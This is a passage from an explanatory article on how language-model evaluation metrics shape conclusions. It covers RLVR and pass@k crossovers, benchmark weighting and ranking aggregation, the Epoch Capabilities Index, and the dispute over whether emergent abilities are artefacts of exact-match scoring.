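Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) responded in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* by changing the metric again. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, credits an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought, are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version trained by RLVR. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it had no advantage on Minerva.

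Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer could improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share s of the model's solutions are sound. The average reward is sα + (1 − s)β. A sound solution has an expected reward of α, which is higher than the average by (1 − s)(α − β). This difference is positive, so training makes sound solutions more common.

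The argument depends on α being larger than β, which is not guaranteed. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, found that models could solve many tasks in a set of reasoning puzzles without writing any reasoning. On some tasks, RLVR raised accuracy even though the written reasoning neither influenced the answer nor contained enough information for an outside checker to derive the answer.

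CoT-Pass@K also needs a judge, since nobody can read hundreds of thousands of solutions. Wen and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters. A judge's mistakes accumulate over many attempts, just as lucky guesses do. If it approves 1% of flawed solutions, a model that reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 100 times has a 63% chance of getting credit at least once. The researchers had the judge mark each solution several times, and the trained model kept its lead on the AIME problems even when a solution counted only if every verdict was favourable. This is good evidence that some of the base model's success at large k came from flawed reasoning, at least on those problems.

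### Token limits and statistical noise

Many published crossovers may be weaker evidence than they look. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, developed a test that requires the trained model to be reliably ahead at some small k and reliably behind at some larger one. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, one met this standard, but only narrowly, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence.

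The token limit can also create or hide a crossover, because unfinished answers count as wrong and base models tend to run out of tokens more often. Chen Yang compared the trained model DeepScaleR with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model ran out on 31% of attempts and DeepScaleR on 12%, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but not by enough to rule out chance. At 32,000 the crossover was statistically clear.

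A base model can overtake trained models as the number of attempts grows, but this is not a general rule. On 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit, the base model overtook two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters at between 11 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss. Chen Yang also did four training runs on one 1.5-billion-parameter model. All four versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

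Token limits also affect pass@1. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the versions their RLVR training started from, which already wrote long chains of reasoning. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from how often the model finished its answer within the limit. Where the starting model already had enough tokens, most of the gain came from more often solving problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. Problems on which the starting model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong added at most 2.1 percentage points. Eight attempts are too few to show that a problem is out of reach, but more attempts would probably have left fewer such problems, which strengthens the result.

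### Problems gained and problems lost

A small change in pass@256 can hide much larger changes on individual problems. Chen Yang describes two AIME problems that a base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After RLVR, the model solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. The model improved on hard problems on average, and the losses at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which it gave the same wrong answer almost every time after training.

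*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation. RLVR typically samples about eight solutions per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or 92%, and training then has no correct solution to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the same network, and the model may stop producing the rare correct solution before it is rewarded.

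Training can also make new problems solvable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. Much of the loss came late in training. Averaged over two tests, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

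Liu (2026) argues in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that some loss is unavoidable. Liu treats a model as choosing among solution strategies whose probabilities add up to 1, so making one strategy more likely makes others less likely. If each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, every gain in pass@1 must reduce success on at least one problem. If, in addition, only below-average strategies can solve the hardest problems, the base model always overtakes the trained one at large k. The proofs are about this simplified setup, and Liu shows that the loss can be avoided if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

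Several experiments in 2026 avoided the loss or reversed it:

- Chen and colleagues concentrated training on problems that the model rarely or never solved. On a set of olympiad problems, pass@1 rose from 28.5% to 37.1% and pass@256 stayed at 78.5%. A standard RLVR algorithm reduced pass@256 to 68.7%.
- Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a few solutions from a teacher to each round of training. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR changed it by −0.5. The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, so reinforcement learning cannot take all the credit.
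- *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. After 256 attempts per problem, the trained model had solved 96.3% and its starting model 85.7%. The trained model alone solved 33 of the problems, and the starting model alone solved one.

A large gain may require few changes to what the base model writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. The hybrid scored 18.4% on pass@1, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one. At k = 256, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, though the hybrid needed both models to run at every step. Simply making the base model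 start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain in pass@1. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that training changed which outputs a model produces but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

The evidence favours a narrower claim than Yue and colleagues made. Ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and often leaves it unable to solve a few others that it previously could. Different training data or methods can extend what it solves. These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger training runs at leading developers. A researcher claiming that training added or removed an ability should report pass@1 and pass@k at the same generous token limit, and the number of problems gained and lost.

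### Every average contains weights

Averaging across tasks raises a similar problem. Suppose a benchmark has 700 arithmetic questions, 200 programming questions and 100 medical questions, and two models achieve these accuracies:

| | Arithmetic | Programming | Medicine | Average over questions | Average over subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90% | 50% | 55% | 78.5% | 65.0% |
| Model D | 80% | 65% | 70% | 76.0% | 71.7% |

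C scores higher if every question counts equally, and D scores higher if every subject counts equally. Neither choice is neutral. Weighting questions equally gives arithmetic 70% of the weight, perhaps only because arithmetic questions are easy to write. Weighting subjects equally gives one medical question as much influence as seven arithmetic questions. C is 10 points ahead in arithmetic and 15 behind in the other two subjects, so it leads whenever arithmetic has more than 60% of the weight.

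The choice of tasks can unintentionally change the weights. If the benchmark's designers split arithmetic into four similar subjects, the average over subjects would give arithmetic two thirds of the weight and put C ahead. The spread of scores also matters. Even with equal weights, a subject where models' scores range from 20% to 90% will affect the ranking far more than one where they range from 88% to 92%.

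Some composite indices publish their weights, as Artificial Analysis does for its Intelligence Index, so readers can substitute their own. If one model is better than another on every task, it ranks higher under any positive weights. If each model is better on some tasks, the weights should reflect the intended use. For example, a hospital comparing C and D has little reason to give the arithmetic questions much weight.

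### Tasks as voters

An evaluator can try to avoid the problem of different scales by ranking the models on each task and combining the rankings. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They call benchmarks that combine rankings ordinal and those that average scores cardinal.

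When models are compared by their average rank across tasks, adding a new model can reverse the order of two others, even though neither has changed. Suppose model E beats model F on three tasks and F beats E on two. E's average rank is 1.4 and F's is 1.6, so E leads. Now a third model, G, joins the leaderboard. It is worse than F on all five tasks, but it beats E on the two tasks where F does. E drops to third place on those two, so its average rank becomes 1.8, while F's stays at 1.6 and F takes the lead.

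The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three candidates, no rule for turning any set of individual rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions: it ranks one candidate above another whenever every voter does, it orders any two candidates only by how voters rank those two, and it does not let a single voter decide everything. A benchmark that combines the rankings of models on each task and meets the first condition must therefore either let other models affect the order of two models or follow a single task. Averaging scores prevents other models from affecting that order, but changing the scale of one task's scores can reverse it even if the order on that task stays the same.

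For seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt measured diversity, meaning how much the ranking of the models differs from task to task, and sensitivity to changes that should be irrelevant. The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. If every task ranks the models in the same way, reweighting the tasks doesn't change the overall order, but most of the tasks are redundant. If the rankings differ, the tasks provide more information, but the overall order depends heavily on how the evaluator combines them. An unstable ranking may therefore mean that the models have different strengths, in which case the results for each task are more useful than the overall order.

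### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

An average also requires results for every model on the same tests. Developers rarely run old models on new benchmarks, and they stop using old benchmarks once scores approach 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines these incomplete results using item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimate test-takers' ability and question difficulty together.

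In a common version, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and the slope, a, determines how quickly it rises with ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind the index, applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. Each model has one capability value, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

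Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 3. The curve gives these expected scores:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model with capability 1 | 73% | 12% |
| Model with capability 4 | 98% | 73% |

An old model that took only the easy test and a new one that took only the hard test would both score 73%. If enough other models took both tests, the method can estimate how much harder the hard test is and place the two models three units apart. This lets researchers follow progress over a longer period than any one benchmark covers. The method also changes the apparent size of improvements. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units of capability, and going from 98% to 99% takes 0.7.

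The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 when it introduced the index in 2025, so a score of 150 does not mean that a model is 15% more capable than one that scores 130. Time horizons, by contrast, express ability as the length of the tasks a model can finish.

Giving each model a single capability number also hides differences like the one between C and D, because the method treats the rest of their strengths and weaknesses as error. The result still depends on the choice of tasks. If most of the available benchmarks test mathematics and programming, the index will mainly reflect those skills. The fitted slopes also give some benchmarks more influence than others.

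It may also be unclear what the number represents. Kearns used results from a public leaderboard of open models to examine related methods, which extract a few underlying factors from many benchmark scores. The dominant factor appeared to mostly reflect model size, since larger models tend to do better on almost everything. When Kearns accounted for size separately, that factor disappeared, and the remaining ones predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws. Kearns did not study the Epoch index, but the same concern applies to any single factor drawn from models of very different sizes.

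An index of this kind is therefore better for tracking general progress over several years than for choosing a model for a particular job. A buyer choosing a model can check where its benchmark scores differ from those the index predicts. A model that scores well below its predicted result on medical questions is a poor choice for a hospital, even if it has the highest index.

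## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a sudden jump

A scoring function can change the shape of a scaling curve as well as the order of models on a leaderboard. In 2022 many AI researchers thought language models gained some abilities abruptly as they grew, because scores on certain tasks stayed near zero in small models and rose sharply in large ones. A year later, three researchers at Stanford University argued that the choice of metric had created many of these jumps.

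### The claim of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a scaling curve, the score stays near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it. They argued that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted this rise.

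Their best-known example is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which ranges from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The models were given a few solved examples and then a problem such as "What is 556 plus 497?" *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, also from 2022, reports accuracy below 1% for every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80% for the 175-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues placed the onset of four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion parameters.

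"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of other cases, including unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and passing exams in 57 subjects. One of them, the Word in Context test, shows how a flat curve can mislead. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In a standard set-up, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected a weakness in the model's design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

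The claim mattered for safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites an open letter in which more than 1,000 signatories asked for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warned of "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

The addition example is now out of date. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters solved 100% of simple addition problems, and that two other models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, solved at least 98.5%. None of them had special training in arithmetic. Wei and colleagues had expected such changes. They pointed out that the size at which an ability appears also depends on the training data and the model's design, and that on 14 tasks a 62-billion-parameter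 PaLM model beat chance where larger models from other families did not.

### Early doubts about the scores

Wei and colleagues also warned that scoring long answers by exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and they examined this possibility in two ways.

They first looked at the cross-entropy loss of Google's LaMDA models on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to chance on these tasks, but their loss was already falling with size, so they were improving in a way that the scores missed. On the three tasks that required written answers, however, the loss curve also bent at about the size where the score began to rise sharply, which means the change was not confined to the score.

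Wei and colleagues then rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The jumps remained, so they concluded that exact match could not fully explain them.

Partial credit does not guarantee a smooth curve, which weakens this second check. BLEU counts matching sequences of one, two, three and four words and takes the geometric mean of the four results, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a three-word answer that matches its reference perfectly but scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

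### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the assumption that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss = (c/N)^α,

where c and α are positive constants. They use this form only for illustration, since any smooth decline would serve. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so

p = e^(−loss) = e^(−(c/N)^α).

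As N grows, the loss approaches zero and p rises smoothly towards 1. For an answer of L tokens, each right independently with probability p, the two formulas introduced earlier apply:

chance of an exact match ≈ p^L
expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p).

The second formula is an approximation to the token edit distance that ignores missing and surplus tokens. (An appendix to the paper gives it as L(1 − ε), but defines ε as the error rate, so the correct expression is Lε.)

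The table applies the formulas to an answer of ten tokens. The first column assumes that the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

| Model size (smallest = 1) | Loss per token | p | Chance of exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 520 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 32,000 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.3 |

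When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model makes two fewer mistakes per answer, but exact match gains only three percentage points because nearly every answer still contains at least one error. The next rise, from 0.7 to 0.9, also removes two mistakes per answer but adds 32 points. A researcher who sees only exact match would conclude that the two smaller models cannot do the task, even though the second makes 40% fewer mistakes than the first.

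When answers are longer, the score rises only at larger model sizes. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) derive that if an answer has k parts that must all be correct, a model must be about k^(1/α) times larger to reach the same score as on a single part, where α is the exponent that sets how fast loss falls with model size. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, an answer twice as long requires a model ten times larger. This fits the GPT-3 results, in which only larger models could do longer sums, although longer sums may also be harder for other reasons.

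Under the power law, longer answers shift the exact-match curve to the right on a logarithmic axis but do not make it steeper. How the improvement looks therefore depends on which model sizes are available. If the answers are short, the available models may all lie on the upper part of the curve, and progress looks ordinary. For long answers, most of the models may lie on the flat part, with only the largest on the slope.

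Multiple-choice questions need a different argument, because the model chooses just one option. Suppose there are two options, and five models of increasing size give the correct one probabilities of 0.40, 0.44, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.56. Only the last two models choose it, because its probability is then above one half, so the grades are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The average over a whole test will jump only if the correct option's probability passes one half at about the same model size on many questions, and otherwise it will climb gradually.

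The threshold alone does not explain the 2022 results. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together in the smaller models and separated at about the size where accuracy rose substantially.

### What the formulas assume

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent and that the error rate varies between tokens. Independence affects the chance of an exact match but not the expected number of wrong tokens. In the row of the table where 90% of tokens are right, answers contain one wrong token on average, however the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent, 35% of answers are perfect. If they cluster, so that the model gets one answer in ten entirely wrong and the rest entirely right, 90% are perfect. If every answer contains exactly one error, none are perfect.

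Errors plausibly cluster in arithmetic, since a model that mishandles a carry may get several digits wrong. When errors cluster, exact match stays closer to p and the long flat start is shorter. Differences between questions have a similar effect. If p is 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.81 on the other half, the average is still 0.9, but 51% of the ten-token answers are perfect.

The relationship between loss and exact match also holds without assuming that tokens are independent. If a model samples each token according to its probabilities, its chance of writing a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of that answer's tokens, each given the correct earlier tokens. That product equals e^(−total loss), where total loss is the sum of the losses on the answer's tokens. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this relationship in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution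 Evaluation* to connect loss with success on a task.

Exact match explains the long flat stretch in the GPT-3 curve for three-digit addition more convincingly than the steep rise at the end. If the sums were all equally hard and the models sampled their answers, the same relationship would imply a total loss of about 2.5 at 8% accuracy and about 0.22 at 80%. The loss on the answers would then have fallen elevenfold while the number of parameters grew thirteenfold, which is much faster than the loss on ordinary text usually falls. Part of the steepness could come from the models always writing the most probable token, because a digit then changes from wrong to right as soon as the correct token becomes the most probable.

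### Small tests record rare successes as zero

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. A larger model that succeeds once in 100 attempts succeeds ten times as often, but it still has a 37% chance of scoring zero. A chart of the scores may therefore show both models at zero.

Hu and colleagues define a test's resolution as the smallest difference in success probability that it can detect. For accuracy on n questions, the resolution is roughly 1/n, since the score can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined has 32 questions, so its score moves in steps of about three percentage points. As a rule of thumb, a score of zero is compatible with any true success rate up to about 3/n, or 3% on a test of 100 questions.

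*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3 on 2,000 problems for each arithmetic task. A test of that size would usually detect a success rate of one in 1,000, since the model would get two answers right on average and have a 14% chance of getting none. A success rate of one in 10,000 would usually go undetected, because the model would score zero 82% of the time.

Low resolution affects exact match more than edit distance. If a model gets each token right with probability p = 0.5, a hundred ten-token answers will contain about 500 correct tokens but only 0.1 exact matches on average. An evaluator can therefore track a weak model's progress with a small test by counting correct tokens, but needs a much larger test to track it by counting exact matches.

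Hu and colleagues developed PassUntil, a way to measure tiny success rates without writing more questions. A model answers the same question repeatedly until it has succeeded a set number of times, usually once or twice. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. If sampling stops after one success and that success comes on attempt 40,000, the estimate is 1/40,000. An estimate from a single success is very noisy, but averaging over many questions reduces the noise.

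Hu and colleagues gave models up to 100,000 attempts at each question. Small models had success rates of around 0.00001, and the rates rose steadily with model size. On an ordinary test of 2,000 questions, a model with a success rate that low would score zero 98% of the time. One of the tasks, guessing a film from a series of emojis, was a standard example of an emergent ability. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could produce those by accident.

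PassUntil works only if random guesses almost never succeed. On a question with four options, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides small improvements. Calculating the success rate from the model's probabilities cannot always replace PassUntil, because a problem may have several correct solutions and different token sequences can produce the same text.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

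Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. The first test used four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, after seeing two solved examples. The researchers scored the same answers by both accuracy and token edit distance, so any difference between the curves had to come from the metric.

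When answers of four or five digits were scored by accuracy, performance stayed near zero and then jumped. Scoring the same answers by edit distance showed steady improvement from one model to the next. Accuracy fell geometrically as answers became longer, and edit distance grew almost in proportion to length, roughly as predicted.

The researchers then generated more test problems to measure accuracy more finely. Every model, including the smallest, scored above chance on both tasks. The earlier tests had been too small to detect that the smaller models could do a little arithmetic.

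This is strong evidence that exact match and small tests exaggerated the jump, but weaker evidence that the underlying progress was smooth, because four models are too few to show much about the shape of the curve. None had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and edit distance might have improved gradually or suddenly within that 26-fold gap. Schaeffer and colleagues list too few large models as a third cause of apparent jumps, alongside the choice of metric and small tests.

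Alpay and Alakkad found the same pattern in a group of 2026 language models that did not include the strongest. The models had to fill in several fields of a short mathematical certificate. When credit required every field to be correct, scores stayed near zero until one model suddenly did well. A graded score for the same task rose smoothly across the models.

### Which metrics produced the jumps

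If large models acquire abilities suddenly, the jumps should appear under any reasonable metric, but if the choice of metric causes the jumps, they should be concentrated in a few metrics. Most of the model families in question were not open to outside researchers, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this pattern in published BIG-Bench results.

They used the "emergence score" from BIG-Bench, which divides the difference between a model family's highest and lowest scores by the typical change from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). The result is negative if the lowest score comes at a larger size than the highest. A family that scores 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 as model size increases has an emergence score of 40/10, or 4. One that scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 has an emergence score of 40/1, or 40.

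Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed signs of emergence. (Stanford HAI's article gives the total as 29.) Since a high emergence score only suggests a jump, the researchers also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei compiled by hand. The abilities on that list appeared under four metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under just two, multiple-choice grade and exact match.

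The Stanford explanation predicts this concentration, but the 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use each metric. A very common metric would be involved in many of the jumps even if it caused none of them. With so many combinations of task, metric and model family, a few jumps could also occur by chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on the LaMDA family, whose answers were available through BIG-Bench. They selected tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped. When they rescored these tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared, which shows that the models' probabilities had been changing before the grade did. The correct answers had not necessarily become steadily more probable, because a Brier score can improve even when the probability of the correct answer does not.

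### Creating jumps in image models

For the third test, the researchers tried to produce jumps in computer vision, where they knew of no claims of emergent abilities. They trained three kinds of network at a range of sizes.

The first kind of network compresses a small photograph and reconstructs it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff. With suitable cutoffs, the larger networks suddenly appeared to gain the ability to reconstruct images.

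The other two experiments used all-or-nothing scoring, like exact match. Transformers' scores on classifying handwritten characters rose gradually when the researchers scored one character at a time, but jumped when a success required three correct classifications in a row. The scores of older image-recognition networks on handwritten digits also jumped when credit required getting six, eight or ten right together. The jump was especially clear when the researchers plotted only a few of the network sizes.

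These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump on its own. They cannot show that metrics created the jumps in language models, since the researchers chose the cutoffs and group sizes to produce a jump. However, the curves they deliberately produced looked much like the published curves for language models, so the shape of a curve is poor evidence of a sudden change inside a model.

### How far the claim goes

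The paper's claim became more cautious between preprint and publication. Schaeffer and colleagues first described the choice of metric as "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, then changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" in the published version. They add that nothing in the paper "should be interpreted as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities".

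Schaeffer went further in public, telling Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". That forecast is broader than the experiments support. They show that some apparent jumps hide earlier progress, which an evaluator can detect with a different metric or a larger test. Evaluators may still not know which abilities to test for, and some important abilities may have no measurable early stage.

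Smooth progress on one metric may also be of little use to people who rely on a model. An accountant who needs correct totals gains nothing when the average number of wrong digits falls from five to three. The published paper acknowledges that the best metric depends on human preferences, which may have thresholds.

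## Judging whether a jump comes from the model or from the score

The gap between smooth progress and practical usefulness is one of several objections to the idea that metrics create the jumps. Some researchers have also found jumps that remain when the metric changes. In their survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) raise three objections to the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues.

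### When a smooth score measures the wrong thing

The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is one token, the answers 2724 and 9725 both have an edit distance of 1, although the first is wrong by 7,000 and the second by 1. Berti and colleagues conclude that edit distance rewards answers that resemble the right one, and they doubt that it reflects reasoning. They add that the edit-distance curves for GPT-3 are less regular than the word "smooth" suggests, and that nobody tested statistically how well the formula fits them.

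Schaeffer and colleagues used edit distance to test whether the models' answers were changing, not whether they were good enough to use. A model that gets three digits out of four right has learned something that a model with no correct digits has not. The researchers also found, using exact match on a larger test, that even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance, so that finding does not depend on edit distance.

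However, the reply has a weakness, because edit distance adds up errors across the answer, and a total can change smoothly even when its parts change suddenly. If models suddenly learned to calculate the last digit at one model size, the tens digit at the next size, and so on, edit distance would fall by about one at each size, and four sudden changes would look like steady progress. Scoring each digit position separately would reveal them.

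Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. Xia and colleagues found that the perplexity of the correct option (the exponential of its loss) fell smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues object that the perplexity of the incorrect options was falling too, and that a gap between correct and incorrect options opened only near the end of training. A model has to tell the options apart to choose correctly, so the perplexity of the correct option can fall for a long time without the model's choices improving.

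Smoothness and validity therefore often conflict. A score that registers every small improvement will usually reward some changes that users do not care about, while a score that matches what users need may stay at zero for a long time. For arithmetic, the total loss on the whole answer is a reasonable compromise. It changes gradually with the model's probabilities, but reaches zero only when the model is certain of every digit. The total loss does not reflect the difference in numerical error between answering 2724 and answering 9725, so an evaluator who cares about the size of errors should also report the typical numerical error.

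### What a logarithmic axis hides

When Schaeffer and colleagues enlarged their arithmetic tests, they plotted accuracy on a logarithmic vertical axis, on which every tenfold rise looks the same size. Berti and colleagues point out that accuracy rose from below 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest for answers of three to five digits. They ask why this is not a significant jump, and reject the claim that the emergent abilities "evaporate" with better statistics.

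The steep rise is consistent with the metric explanation, which predicts that exact match on long answers will stay low and then climb quickly. If this explanation is right, the smaller models had some ability, and a logarithmic axis is the right way to check, because 0.01% and 1% look the same on a linear one. But "evaporate" is too strong a word, because a model that gets nearly every sum right is useful in a way that one with 10% accuracy is not, and this difference is obvious only on a linear axis. Evaluators should therefore publish both the linear and the logarithmic plot.

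### Where to set the cut-off for emergence

The third objection is about the emergence score, which divides the range of a model family's scores by the typical change from one size to the next. According to Berti and colleagues, the Stanford researchers counted a combination of task, metric and model family as emergent only if this score exceeded 100. The survey gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%:

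- The changes are 5, 10 and 70 points.
- Their squares are 25, 100 and 4,900. The median is 100, and its square root is 10.
- The range is 90 − 5 = 85, so the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5.

Most people would call the last change a jump, but its score is far below 100. The score is also below the range of 20 to 100 that Berti and colleagues think might reasonably count as emergent, so their proposal would exclude their own example.

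No fixed cut-off for the emergence score would work well, because a perfectly steady rise scores 3 with four models and 9 with ten. A score of 8.5 therefore suggests a jump if there are four models, but is nothing unusual if there are ten. The score also depends heavily on noise among the weak models. If four models score 0%, 0%, 0% and 61% by exact match, the median change is zero, so the emergence score is infinite. If they score 24%, 27%, 25% and 85% on a multiple-choice test, the range is the same, but small fluctuations around chance reduce the emergence score to about 20.

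A lower cut-off would also pick up more accidental jumps, because there are so many results to search. Schaeffer and colleagues roughly estimate that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, or some 88,000 combinations. The objection weakens their claim that at most five metrics showed signs of emergence. It does not affect Jason Wei's hand-compiled list, where the same two metrics dominated, or the rescoring of the GPT-3 and LaMDA answers, because neither used the cut-off.

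### A threshold in the training loss

In 2024, Du and colleagues identified a different problem with the LaMDA result. They calculated the Brier score of a model that gives every option equal probability on each of the four rescored tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. The smaller models' Brier scores had improved, but perhaps only because the models had become less confident in wrong answers. The calculation assumes that the Stanford team divided each Brier score by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred from the plotted values.

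Their own experiments used models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested each model about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions, and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores. On eight of the sets, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in both languages.

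For the two exams, Du and colleagues also calculated a continuous score, the average probability of the correct choice. It too improved only after the loss fell below the threshold, so right-or-wrong marking had not caused the flat stretch. They redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher training loss but present in models with lower training loss.

This is good evidence against the idea that a continuous metric always reveals earlier progress. It is weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Still, someone who saw only the flat part of the curve could not have predicted the rise. Evaluators also cannot apply the 2.2 threshold to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens. Berti and colleagues also cite Elhady and colleagues (2025), who found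 that two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after a change in the type of data.

### Success and failure across random seeds

Published scaling curves usually include one training run per model size. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, examined how much the seed matters. For each of several model sizes, they trained 200 small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards, with hints to help them match up the digits.

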